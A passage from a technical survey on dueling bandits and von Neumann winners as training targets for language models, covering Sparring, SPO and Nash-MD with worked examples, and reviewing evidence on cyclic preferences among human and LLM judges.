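4. The first copy receives r as its reward, and the second receives −r.

For rewards between −1 and 1, Exp4.P has the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

B = 12 · √(K · T · ln(N/δ)).

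The bound on regret follows from using this guarantee twice. Let r(a,b) be the result that a duel between a and b would have in a given round, whether or not it takes place, and let S be the first copy's total reward. For any policy π, the first copy's guarantee gives

S ≥ Σ r(π(x(t)), b(t)) − B.

The second copy's total reward is −S. Its guarantee, together with the rule r(a,b) = −r(b,a), gives

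−S ≥ Σ r(π(x(t)), a(t)) − B.

When the two inequalities are added, S cancels and leaves

Σ [r(π(x(t)), a(t)) + r(π(x(t)), b(t))] ≤ 2B.

On average, each result r is twice the corresponding margin, and random fluctuations add a term of at most order B. The regret is therefore at most of order √(K · T · ln(N/δ)). Each guarantee holds against any sequence of opponents, so the bound holds however well or badly the opposing copy plays, and even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preference matrices.

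Ailon and colleagues note that when utilities can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT). Sparring's bound therefore has nearly the best possible dependence on K and T in this setting.

The worst-case bound for Borda regret grows faster than Sparring's, like T^(2/3), because the learner may have to play bad options to find the winner. In Sparring, each copy of the learner only has to do well against the options the other copy chooses, so every duel directly measures what the learner is trying to improve. However, the two regrets use different standards, and low regret by one doesn't imply low regret by the other.

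*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* also treats Sparring as two players in a game and equates strong regret with the sum of their individual regrets. Since the game is symmetric, a single learner can play both sides, as some later methods for training language models do.

If only the quality of the final policy matters, a learner can run Sparring for m rounds and average the first copy's probabilities over those rounds. This average is an approximate von Neumann winner with an error of order √(K · ln(N/δ)/m).

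These bounds depend on the number of policies, N, only through its logarithm. If specifying a policy takes 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ policies. Ignoring δ, reaching a given error with that many policies takes only about ten times as many rounds as with a thousand. But Exp4.P's memory and running time grow in proportion to N, and no computer can store 10³⁰ weights.

### Searching the policies with a classifier

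Dudík and colleagues designed two more algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, that never list the policies. Both first collect data and then compute a lottery from it.

During the first m rounds, the learner draws both options uniformly at random and records the context, the pair and the outcome. Each record yields a crude estimate of that round's whole preference matrix. The estimated margin of the left option over the right one is K²/2 if the left option won and −K²/2 if it lost, and the estimate for every other pair is zero. With five options, a win gives an estimated margin of 12.5. Real margins cannot exceed 0.5, but the estimates are correct on average because each ordered pair is drawn with probability only 1/25.

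The learner estimates the margin of one policy over another by looking up the options the two policies would have chosen in each recorded context and averaging the corresponding entries. It uses the same records for every pair of policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, all N² estimates are simultaneously accurate to within order K · √(ln(N/δ)/m). A lottery that does well in the estimated game therefore also does well in the real one.

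Random exploration collects less useful data than an algorithm that adapts its duels to earlier results. But Dudík and colleagues point out that random exploration is often more practical, because many large commercial systems cannot update their exploration while they run.

To solve the estimated game, the algorithms rely on a classification oracle, a procedure that takes a loss for each option in each recorded context and returns the policy in Π with the lowest total loss. Training a classifier is the same kind of problem, with contexts as examples, options as labels, and some mistakes penalized more than others. To find the strongest reply to any mixture of policies, the learner sets each option's loss to the mixture's estimated margin over that option and runs the oracle on these losses.

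SparringFPL lets two players compete on the recorded data, without any new duels. It uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, a method that Kalai and Vempala published in 2003. In each step, both players do the following:

1. Add up the cost of each option in each recorded context against everything the other player has chosen so far.
2. Add a small random number to each total.
3. Call the oracle to find the policy with the lowest total cost.

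The final lottery draws with equal probability from the policies the first player chose along the way. Without the random numbers, each player would always choose the best reply to the past, and an opponent who predicted these replies could exploit them.

In ProjectedGD, only one player learns gradually. That player keeps a mixture of policies, and the oracle finds the strongest reply to it. The algorithm then adjusts the mixture's choices slightly to improve its result against that reply. If no mixture of policies in Π would make the adjusted choices, further calls to the oracle find a mixture whose choices are close to them. The final lottery is the average of all the mixtures.

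Both algorithms need on the order of (K²/ε²) · ln(N/δ) exploration rounds to reach an error of ε. SparringFPL calls the oracle on the order of (K⁶/ε⁴) · ln(N/δ) times, and ProjectedGD on the order of K⁸/ε⁴ times. ProjectedGD therefore needs fewer calls when K² is much smaller than ln(N/δ), which happens when there are few options but very many policies.

These numbers are still large. With five options, 10³⁰ policies, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, the learner needs about 180,000 exploration rounds. The bounds then allow about 11 billion oracle calls for SparringFPL and 4 billion for ProjectedGD, and each call trains a classifier. The proofs assume that the oracle always finds the best policy. Dudík and colleagues hope that ordinary classification software will do well enough in practice, but they did not test the algorithms.

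Separating exploration from exploitation also raises regret. Each of the m exploration rounds can add a fixed amount, and the error of the resulting lottery can add regret of order T · K · √(ln(N/δ)/m) over the remaining rounds. These two amounts balance when m is of order K^(2/3) · T^(2/3) · ln(N/δ)^(1/3), which is then also the order of the total regret. For a million rounds in the example above, the total is about 122,000, compared with about 19,000 for Sparring with Exp4.P, again ignoring constants.

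Dudík and colleagues thus had one algorithm with nearly optimal regret that was too slow for large sets of policies, and two that could handle such sets but had higher regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy combined these advantages in MinMaxDB, which learns a function that predicts the preference matrix from the context. To do so, they assumed that the true function is among the candidates. This assumption, known as realizability, is weaker than assuming a utility, because the predicted matrices can contain cycles.

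MinMaxDB also needs an oracle, a regression method that predicts the outcomes of duels and updates its predictions after each one. For a finite set F of candidate functions, MinMaxDB's best-response regret is of order √(K · T · log|F|). Without contexts, its bound is of order √(K³T), a factor of K above the best possible rate. Its running time per round exceeds that of the regression method by a factor polynomial in K.

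If none of the candidate functions is correct, low best-response regret may be impossible, whereas a learner can always achieve low regret against a fixed set of policies. Saha and Krishnamurthy found that existing techniques for ordinary contextual bandits do not yield an efficient algorithm with regret of order √T in this case. They left open whether such an algorithm exists.

### When only a few options matter

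A von Neumann winner often gives most options a probability of zero. The remaining options are called its support. In the five-option table, the support contains three options, and the supports measured in search data were also small. A learner that could identify the support early would have fewer options to explore.

Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues (2016), in *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits*, turned this into a better bound for problems without contexts. If the von Neumann winner is unique and its support contains s options, their algorithm has regret of order

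√(sT) + C(P),

up to logarithmic factors. The term C(P) depends on the preference matrix but does not grow with T. The best earlier bound was of order √(KT), so with 100 options and a support of three, the part that grows with T shrinks by a factor of about six.

As Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe it, the SPAR2 algorithm estimates the preference matrix from the duels so far, with a confidence interval for each entry, and removes any option that cannot belong to the support. Two copies of Exp3, an algorithm that handles changing rewards and doesn't use contexts, then spar by each choosing one of the remaining options to duel. These duels improve the estimates, so SPAR2 can remove more options.

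An option that loses to the von Neumann winner cannot be in the support, as with options 4 and 5 above. But the loss can be very narrow. The lottery beats option 5 by only 0.008, a margin that would take about 43,000 direct duels to detect at δ = 0.05. When the margin is this small, C(P) can be large, and the smaller support helps only after many rounds.

Balsubramani and colleagues' bound also grows faster than necessary when a single option beats all the others. The support then contains only that option, so s = 1 and the bound grows like √T, while RUCB's regret grows only like log T.

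## How the von Neumann winner became a training target for language models

Developers can also train a language model toward a von Neumann winner. The parts of a contextual dueling bandit then correspond to those of language model training as follows.

| Dueling bandit | Language model training |
|---|---|
| Context | Prompt |
| Option | Response |
| Policy | Language model |
| Duel | A person's or a judge model's comparison of two responses |
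| Hidden preference matrix | Preference model, a network that estimates p(a,b) for two responses to a prompt |
| Von Neumann winner | Equilibrium policy |
| Sparring between two learners | Self-play, in which one model supplies both responses |

The usual form of RLHF has no counterpart to the preference matrix, because it reduces all comparisons to one score per response. Two methods from 2024 keep the pairwise probabilities. Swamy and colleagues introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), and Munos, Valko and colleagues introduced Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF).

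### Two lines of descent

SPO comes directly from the work on dueling bandits. Swamy and colleagues state that their target, the minimax winner, is the von Neumann winner of Dudík and colleagues under an older name from voting theory. Alekh Agarwal, one of SPO's inventors, also links the two projects, as Dudík and colleagues thank him in their 2015 paper for his comments and discussions.

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin study tasks that require a series of actions, where a judge compares two complete runs. Their goal is also the von Neumann winner, and they show that finding one reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium in a special class of two-player games. Swamy and colleagues build on this reduction but need only one player.

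NLHF's link to dueling bandits is less clear. Munos and colleagues define their target as the Nash equilibrium of a preference model and cite von Neumann's 1928 paper for the minimax theorem, but they do not cite Dudík and colleagues. They mention dueling bandits once, as a problem that was later generalized by research on reinforcement learning from comparisons. Rémi Munos knew the field, since he had co-authored the 2014 paper on RUCB. But NLHF's methods come mainly from research on games such as Stratego, and its main proof uses a lemma from a 2020 paper by Munos and others on games with hidden information. NLHF and SPO have nearly the same target, but only the SPO paper traces it to dueling bandits.

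### Why one learner can replace two

Sparring needs two learners, which for language models would mean storing and training two large networks. Training networks against each other is also often unstable. SPO uses the symmetry of the game to avoid needing a second learner.

Suppose two copies of the same algorithm start from the same policy, and after each round each copy learns every option's average margin over the other copy's policy. In the first round the two policies are identical, so both copies receive the same numbers and make the same update. Their policies are then identical in the second round and, by induction, in every later round, so the second copy is redundant. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the argument still works as long as both copies use the same ones.

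Swamy and colleagues combine this induction with a classical result about pairs of learners to prove their Theorem 2.3. The theorem applies to any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever payoffs it receives. When such an algorithm plays against itself, the average of its policies approaches a von Neumann winner.

The size of the error follows from the earlier link between regret and approximate von Neumann winners. In self-play, the policy's average margin over itself is zero, so the regret R after T rounds is the total margin the best fixed option would have gained against the policy. This means no option can beat the average policy with probability above 1/2 + R/T.

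One suitable algorithm is Hedge, which multiplies each option's probability by e^(η × payoff) after every round and rescales the results to sum to 1. The step size η controls how quickly the policy changes. With Hedge, R/T is at most 2√((ln N)/T) for N options. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of a hundred tokens, so after about 430,000 updates, this bound guarantees that no response beats the average policy more than 60% of the time. But no computer could adjust 10⁴⁷⁰ probabilities even once, so a neural network has to approximate the update.

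The theorem also assumes that the learner sees every option's average margin in each round. Swamy and colleagues prove a second version for a learner that sees only one duel per round. Like Dueling-EXP3, this learner explores a little and gives more weight to options it rarely draws. Its error still shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

### The win rate as a changing reward

In SPO, the reward for a response is its average result against responses from the current policy. In practice, a developer can have the model write several responses to a prompt, compare every pair, and reward each response with its share of wins. Four responses give six comparisons, and a response that wins two of its three receives a reward of 2/3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then makes responses with a high win rate more likely. As the policy improves, the opponents get stronger, so the same response may receive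 a lower reward.

For tasks without prompts, Swamy and colleagues compare each new output with a queue of 10 to 100 recent outputs. A language model cannot reuse old responses this way because both responses in a duel must answer the same prompt. The model must write at least two responses to each prompt, whereas a reward model can score a single response.

When people judge the duels, they cannot respond after every small update, so the developer can freeze the policy, collect a batch of comparisons and make one update from it. SPO's guarantee still holds as long as the batch size stays below the order of √T, or roughly 1,000 comparisons if T is a million.

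The win rate against the current policy is a Borda score with a changing set of opponents. A fitted reward model also ranks responses by Borda score, but RLHF keeps that ranking fixed while training the policy to produce higher-ranked responses. SPO recomputes the ranking against the new policy after each small update.

For example, suppose that A beats B with probability 0.7, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The von Neumann winner picks A and B with probability 5/12 each and C with probability 1/6. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks B first, C second and A last, following their Borda scores of 0.65, 0.5 and 0.35. Starting from a uniform reference policy, RLHF therefore produces C more often than A at any penalty weight τ, even though the von Neumann winner picks A more often than C.

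Swamy and colleagues use this matrix to prove that RLHF can fail to find the von Neumann winner. Their proof gives A and C equal rewards. An actual fit would give them different rewards, but the conclusion would be the same. They also show that DPO will never produce the von Neumann winner here, because even the uniform reference policy fits the comparisons better under DPO's assumptions. Refitting the reward model very often on new responses might fix this, because the ranking would then change with the policy, as it does in SPO.

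### When one policy clearly wins

SPO's general guarantee, an error that shrinks like 1/√T, is slow for an easy problem in which one policy beats all the others. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate under two conditions. The best policy must beat every other by a margin of at least Δ, and no duel between two of the others may have a margin larger than Δ. With N policies and Hedge as the algorithm, the error is then of order

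N · ln T / (Δ · T).

Halving the error now takes only a little more than twice as many rounds, instead of four times as many.

This follows from comparing the winner's payoff with that of any other policy b. Against an opponent other than the winner, the winner gains at least Δ and b gains at most Δ. Against the winner, the winner gains zero and b loses at least Δ. The winner's payoff is therefore never lower than b's, and it is higher whenever the learner gives the winner some probability. Hedge compounds these advantages, so the probability of every other policy shrinks exponentially. After on the order of (N/Δ) · ln T rounds, the learner almost always plays the winner and adds almost no further regret.

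A reward function that explains the preferences does not guarantee this rate, although Swamy and colleagues describe it as the rate for that case. For example, if four options have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 under the Bradley–Terry model, the best option beats the second by a margin of 0.23, but the second beats the fourth by 0.38, so the second condition fails. The condition holds if the option with the higher utility always wins, since all margins are then 0.5.

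### A preference model instead of a reward model

NLHF starts from the same game but focuses more on learning the pairwise probabilities. A preference model receives a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. Developers can begin by asking a language model which of two responses is better, then train it further on people's choices. The training minimizes −log p(winner,loser) over the comparisons, the same loss that developers use for a reward model. Unlike a reward model, the preference model can assign any probability to a pair, so it can represent cycles.

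The fitted probabilities also depend less on how the compared responses were sampled. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best estimate for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, however often that pair appears. But Munos and colleagues prove that when a reward model cannot fit the preferences exactly, some other distribution over the same responses would always lead to different gaps between the fitted rewards.

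When developers alternate between training a model and collecting comparisons of its new responses, they have to refit a reward model each time because the typical opponent has changed. They can keep a preference model, though, and add the new comparisons to its training data. With limited data, a preference model will still be more accurate for the kinds of responses it has seen.

### The regularized game

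Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty to the game for two reasons. The preference model is most reliable for responses like those in its training data, which often come from the reference policy. The developer may also want the trained model to stay close to a policy known to be safe.

Let p(π,ρ) be the probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy ρ. In the regularized game, the first player receives

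p(π,ρ) − τ · KL(π,π_ref) + τ · KL(ρ,π_ref).

Each player's penalty for moving away from the reference policy is subtracted from its own payoff and added to the opponent's, so the two payoffs still add up to 1.

Against a fixed opponent ρ, the problem is the same as in RLHF with the win probability p(y,ρ) as the reward for response y. The best reply is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(p(y,ρ)/τ). At the equilibrium π*, the policy must be the best reply to itself:

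π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(p(y,π*)/τ).

This is the formula for the RLHF policy, except that each response's reward is its chance of beating the equilibrium policy itself.

The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. A version of the minimax theorem for payoffs with this kind of curvature guarantees that one exists. If π1 and π2 were both equilibria, both would be best replies to π1, because equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable. But the formula above gives only one best reply to any opponent, so π1 and π2 must be the same policy. The game without a penalty can have many equilibria, as it did after someone added a copy of an option. The regularized game's equilibrium divides the probability between identical responses in the same proportions as the reference policy.

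The penalty also means the equilibrium policy is not exactly a von Neumann winner. An opponent that moves far enough from the reference policy can beat the equilibrium policy, but by at most τ times the difference between the two policies' KL divergences from the reference.

Maximizing reward and maximizing the chance of winning can lead to different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example in which responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Without any constraint, both goals select B. If the policy must produce A exactly twice as often as B, the highest average reward is 0.73, which comes from producing A two thirds of the time and B one third. A policy that always produces C averages only 0.69 but beats the first policy in 50.5% of duels. B's high reward offsets A's low reward in the average, but each duel B wins counts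 as one win, however large the difference in reward. A strong KL penalty can act like such a constraint.

### How Nash-MD updates the policy

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a family of gradual update methods that includes Hedge. Each update has two steps, with a step size η that changes over time:

1. Form an opponent g from the current policy π and the reference policy: g(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
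2. Make responses that do well against this opponent more likely: the new policy is proportional to g(y) · e^(η · p(y,g)).

The opponent is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the two policies' probabilities. A response is likely under this mixture only if it has a reasonable probability under both policies. In an ordinary mixture, each response is drawn from just one of the policies, chosen by a weighted coin toss.

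The second step starts from the mixture, so the policy moves back toward the reference and then toward responses that win. Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π*,new policy) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*,old policy) + 2η².

The first term comes from combining the two steps. Mixing in the reference policy reduces the distance to the equilibrium by the factor 1 − ητ, apart from a correction that depends on how far π* and the opponent are from the reference. The update toward winning responses adds a term that depends on how well π* does against the opponent. The correction and this term sum to η times the amount by which π* falls short of 1/2 in the regularized game against g. Since π* is the equilibrium, it never scores below 1/2 in this game, so the sum is never positive and can be dropped. The remaining term, 2η², is the error from taking a step of finite size.

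With a constant step size, this inequality would guarantee only that the distance eventually falls to about 2η/τ. The step size must therefore shrink. Choosing η = 2/(τ(t+2)) for updates t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives

KL(π*,π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ² · (T+1)),

where π_T is the policy after T updates. At τ = 0.1, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 80,000 updates, and halving τ quadruples that number. A KL divergence of 0.01 is small enough that the policy's chance of winning against any opponent is within about 7 percentage points of the equilibrium's.

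### Two updates on a cycle

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with the same probabilities as in the earlier five-voter example. A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The von Neumann winner picks A with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.2 each. The reference policy is uniform, training starts from it, and τ = 0.1.

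The first step size is 10, so ητ = 1 and the opponent is the reference policy. A wins 50% of duels against it, B wins 56.7% and C wins 43.3%. The first update favors B, the Borda winner. Multiplying by e^(10 × win probability) makes B 1.95 times as likely as A, and C 0.51 times as likely.

The second step size is 6.67, so ητ = 2/3. The opponent is a geometric mixture with a weight of one third on the current policy and two thirds on the reference. It chooses B more often than before and C less often. Because A beats B and B does best against C, A's win probability rises to 51.5% and B's falls to 54.6%.

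| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting policy and first opponent** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Policy after one update** | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| **Second opponent** | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| **Policy after two updates** | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| **Regularized equilibrium** | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| **Von Neumann winner** | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The KL divergence from the equilibrium starts at 0.066, rises to 0.067 after one update and falls to 0.038 after two. A becomes the most likely response at the seventh update, when the divergence is about 0.005. The theorem's bound is 267 after two updates and 100 after seven, so it is too loose to be useful for a problem this small.

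The equilibrium lies between the uniform reference and the von Neumann winner. Because of the penalty, a policy that always produces A beats the equilibrium in 52% of duels in this example. A smaller τ would move the equilibrium closer to the von Neumann winner, but guaranteeing the same accuracy would take more updates.

### Why the last policy matters

The guarantee for Nash-MD applies to the last policy, whereas those for Sparring and SPO apply to an average over all rounds. This matters because a self-playing learner's current policy can keep circling the equilibrium. In the cycle of three voters, where each win has probability 2/3, the current policy might choose A half the time and B and C a quarter each. C does best against this policy, so Hedge raises C's probability and lowers B's. Once C is common, B starts to gain, and then A. With a constant step size, every update moves the policy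 slightly farther from the equal lottery, and only its average stays close.

A small bandit algorithm can easily compute this average, but a language model cannot, because averaging the weights of several networks does not generally average their probabilities. To sample from the mixture, a developer would have to store every past network, pick one at random for each prompt, and run it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand past versions would need about 140 terabytes. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player replies to the average of the opponent's past strategies, has the same problem during training. Nash-MD needs only the current network and the reference network, both of which the KL penalty already requires.

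Other methods also have guarantees for the last policy. Swamy and colleagues note that SPO can obtain one by using optimistic mirror descent, whose updates include a prediction of the next payoff. The closest relative of Nash-MD is ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game, which starts each update from the same geometric mixture but uses the current policy as the opponent. Shani and colleagues proved in 2024 that its last policy also converges, but their bound on the speed, unlike the one for Nash-MD, depends on one over the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy. That quantity is at least 10⁴⁷⁰ if the reference policy gives some probability to all 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of a hundred tokens.

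### From the theorem to a neural network

The theorem assumes a table with a separate probability for every response to every prompt. For an actual language model, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient, a standard way to adjust a network from samples. The current model writes a response y, and the opponent writes a response y′ to the same prompt. The network then raises or lowers the probability of y in proportion to

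p(y,y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Subtracting 1/2 does not change the average update, but it makes individual updates less noisy.

Drawing y′ from the geometric mixture is difficult because computing its probabilities would require a sum over all possible responses. The practical version instead mixes the two networks' predictions one token at a time. This produces a somewhat different distribution over complete responses, and Munos and colleagues leave studying its effect to future work.

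Munos and colleagues also keep the weight on the reference policy fixed during training, whereas in the theorem it is 2/(t+2), which starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero. A fixed weight of 0 is pure self-play, while a weight of 1 trains the model only to beat the reference policy. They tried values between 0 and 1 on a summarization task. Another variant, Nash-EMA, uses an opponent whose weights are a moving average of the model's past weights, which approximates the mixture of past policies with fewer computing resources.

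### What the bounds count

The number T means different things in the bounds for dueling bandits and for Nash-MD. In the bound for Sparring, T is the number of duels someone has to judge. In the bound for Nash-MD, it is the number of updates, each of which uses the exact win probability of every response against the opponent. The human effort goes into training the preference model beforehand. The theorem takes that model as given, so it does not show how many comparisons a developer needs.

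An imperfect preference model can still be useful. If every estimated probability is within ε of the true one, the model's von Neumann winner wins at least 1/2 − ε of its real duels against any opponent. But this guarantee requires accuracy on all pairs, including those with responses that no annotator has seen. Training may also lead the policy toward responses whose win probabilities the preference model overestimates, and the KL penalty limits this shift but does not prevent it.

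Regret accumulated during learning also no longer counts, since language model developers usually care about the model they release, not the poor responses that annotators read beforehand.

Dudík and colleagues let only a limited set of policies compete, whereas Munos and colleagues allow any policy in their theorem. The game then splits into a separate game for each prompt, so Nash-MD can run independently on each one, and the same convergence bound holds on average over the prompts.

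Real language models lie between these two cases. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one prompt changes the responses to others, and the possible policies are again a restricted set. The minimax theorem also requires this set to contain all mixtures of its members. Swamy and colleagues assume that it does, which lets them replace any lottery over policies with a single policy. Networks of a fixed size generally do not satisfy this assumption, so every network of that size may lose to some other one.

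### Later methods

In 2024, several groups developed other ways to approximate the equilibrium with language models. Calandriello and colleagues showed that an online version of Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that works directly with preference probabilities, approximates the equilibrium through self-play. Direct Nash Optimization, by Rosset and colleagues, applies DPO repeatedly to new responses from the current model. REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, fits the differences in reward between pairs of responses. Swamy and colleagues list all three methods as practical approximations to SPO. Shani and colleagues extended the approach to multi-turn conversations, where the judge compares whole dialogues.

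None of these has replaced training on rewards. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO as the standard techniques and begin their theory with complete and transitive preferences. But they note that developers often evaluate the finished model by its win rate against other models, with people or a judge model choosing the better response.

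## Do real preferences have a single winner?

If giving each option a single utility can explain every duel, the option with the highest utility is best under all the definitions of "best". The choice of definition therefore matters only when real preferences can't be explained this way.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no exact ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. A cycle among poor options therefore rules out such a reward function, but there can still be a Condorcet winner. There is no Condorcet winner only when the top options themselves form a cycle.

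The definitions of a winner can also disagree when the preferences contain no cycle, as in the example from Deb and colleagues, where the Condorcet and Borda winners differ. Counts of cycles therefore understate how often the definitions disagree.

### Inconsistency, disagreement and noise

A measured cycle can have several causes. One person may be inconsistent, for example by judging one pair of answers on accuracy and the next on tone. A group of consistent people may disagree as the three voters did. Or the measurement may be poor, because a judge guesses when two answers are equally good or favors whichever comes first.

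A measured cycle rate means little unless it is compared with the rate that noise alone would produce. If a judge tosses a coin for each pair among three equally good answers, two of the eight possible results are cycles, a rate of 25%. Noise also produces cycles when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with the same probability, a single duel per pair produces a cycle 22% of the time. If both probabilities are 0.9, the rate drops to 2%.

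### Search engines

The largest set of measurements comes from web search. Dudík and colleagues drew random subsets of the 136 retrieval functions supplied with MSLR, a Microsoft dataset, and used simulated clicks to determine which function in each pair would win. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

Dudík and colleagues were repeating an earlier experiment, changing only the simulated user. They simulated someone looking for general information on a broad topic, which they consider more realistic than the earlier experiment's perfect user, who examines every document in the list. Zoghi and colleagues had found in their own search data that there was usually still a Condorcet winner as the number of functions grew, so the result may depend heavily on how the simulated users click.

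Even without a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner gave a positive probability to only a few functions. Among more than a million sampled matrices, it never used more than five. In the vast majority, it used one or three, and in fewer than 0.03% it used five. Even numbers are unusual because two functions can share the probability only if they are tied. Otherwise, the one that beats the other takes all of it. Four can share it only if their margins happen to satisfy an exact equation.

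The Copeland rule would usually have chosen from the same few functions. In over 99.9% of the matrices, the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner, and in most it included all of them. The five-option table, where the lottery excludes the Copeland winner, is therefore not typical of this data.

The million matrices are weaker evidence than a million independent ones would be, because they are all parts of a single table for the same 136 functions. A few strong functions can decide the result in a large share of the matrices. The simulated users also all follow the same click model, so the cycles cannot come from people wanting different things. Real users might disagree more, which could create further cycles, or they might share a clear favorite that the click model does not capture.

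### What people's comparisons show

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, provides the closest human data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) starts with 57,477 of its comparisons among 64 models. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The paper splits these votes into a part that one score per model can explain and a cyclic part that such scores cannot. It then simulates the votes 2,000 times under a fitted Bradley–Terry model to estimate how large a cyclic part noise alone would produce.

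The real votes had a larger cyclic part than noise would explain. The excess remained when each pair needed at least 50 votes (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). But a cyclic part does not imply a cycle, as *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out. Suppose scores alone give A a margin of 0.05 over B, B a margin of 0.05 over C, and A a margin of 0.10 over C. A cyclic part of 0.03 raises the first two margins to 0.08 and lowers the third to 0.07. The order is still A, B, C, and C would beat A only if the cyclic part were above 0.10.

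This analysis also compares whole models, so each result averages over many prompts and many voters. Either kind of averaging could produce the cyclic part, even if every voter is consistent. The analysis covers only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models (15%), and the website chose which pairs to show.

Expert rankings suggest the opposite. *TASTE* (2026) had designers rank AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 cases per criterion. Random rankings would have produced majority cycles in 21.1% of cases. The observed rate was at or below that level on all nine criteria and significantly below it on four. If the designers had split into camps with opposed tastes, the rate would have been above 21.1%, so the result suggests a weak shared taste with individual variation. In the sushi survey that Komiyama and colleagues used, one of the 16 kinds was a Condorcet winner.

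Reward models offer indirect evidence about whether preferences over text are cyclic. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic term to a reward model so that it can represent cyclic preferences, which no utility function can. Trained on a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, the extended model had an average benchmark score of 70.95%, only 0.85 points above the Bradley–Terry model. If cycles were common in such data, the gain would probably have been larger, although a benchmark with few cycles could hide the improvement.

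Near ties may be a more common obstacle to a single winner than cycles. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) covers 107 prompts, and three annotators per prompt marked which responses were acceptable. For 79.4% of the prompts, more than one response had majority support, meaning that at least two annotators accepted it. Only 19.6% had exactly one such response. Even without a cycle, the choice among several acceptable responses depends on small differences that noise can easily reverse.

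Nobody appears to have published a count of majority cycles among people who compare written answers to the same prompt. Such a count would need several people to judge every pair among at least three answers.

### Language models as judges

Cycles are better documented for language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models' responses to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805, and asked a judge model to compare all three pairs. They did this for four groups of three models, chosen to have larger or smaller differences in quality.

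With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and for 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every group, not far below the 25% that random choices would give.

Cycle rates on other datasets fall in a similar range. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates for three judges on long-form answers, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports one for GPT-4o on Nectar, a dataset of responses to chatbot prompts.

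| Judge | Material | Non-transitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nectar | 2.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long-form answers | 15.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |

The rates are not strictly comparable because the responses and judging methods differ. These judges are also older than the strongest models of late 2026, but newer judges will not necessarily be more consistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that greater capability does not steadily reduce inconsistency.

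Much of the inconsistency comes from the order in which the judge sees the answers. Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Compared with using a single random order, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose preferences depended on the order for over 96% of instructions. After averaging, GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were often close to 50–50, so small fluctuations decided which answer it preferred.

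Presentation order does not explain all the cycles, because some remained among instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles. Allowing it to declare ties made both problems worse.

Most of the remaining inconsistency comes from close calls. *Pair Difficulty Matters* reports that inconsistency concentrates on pairs of similar quality, where people also tend to disagree, and cites a finding that ties cause 85–90% of transitivity violations. For example, a judge might call A and B equal and B and C equal but prefer A to C, which breaks transitivity without creating a majority cycle. Changing the judging method can also reduce violations. With the same judge model and detailed prompt, the method in *TrustJudge* (2025) lowered the non-transitivity rate for sets of five responses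 by 10.8 to 36.9 percentage points.

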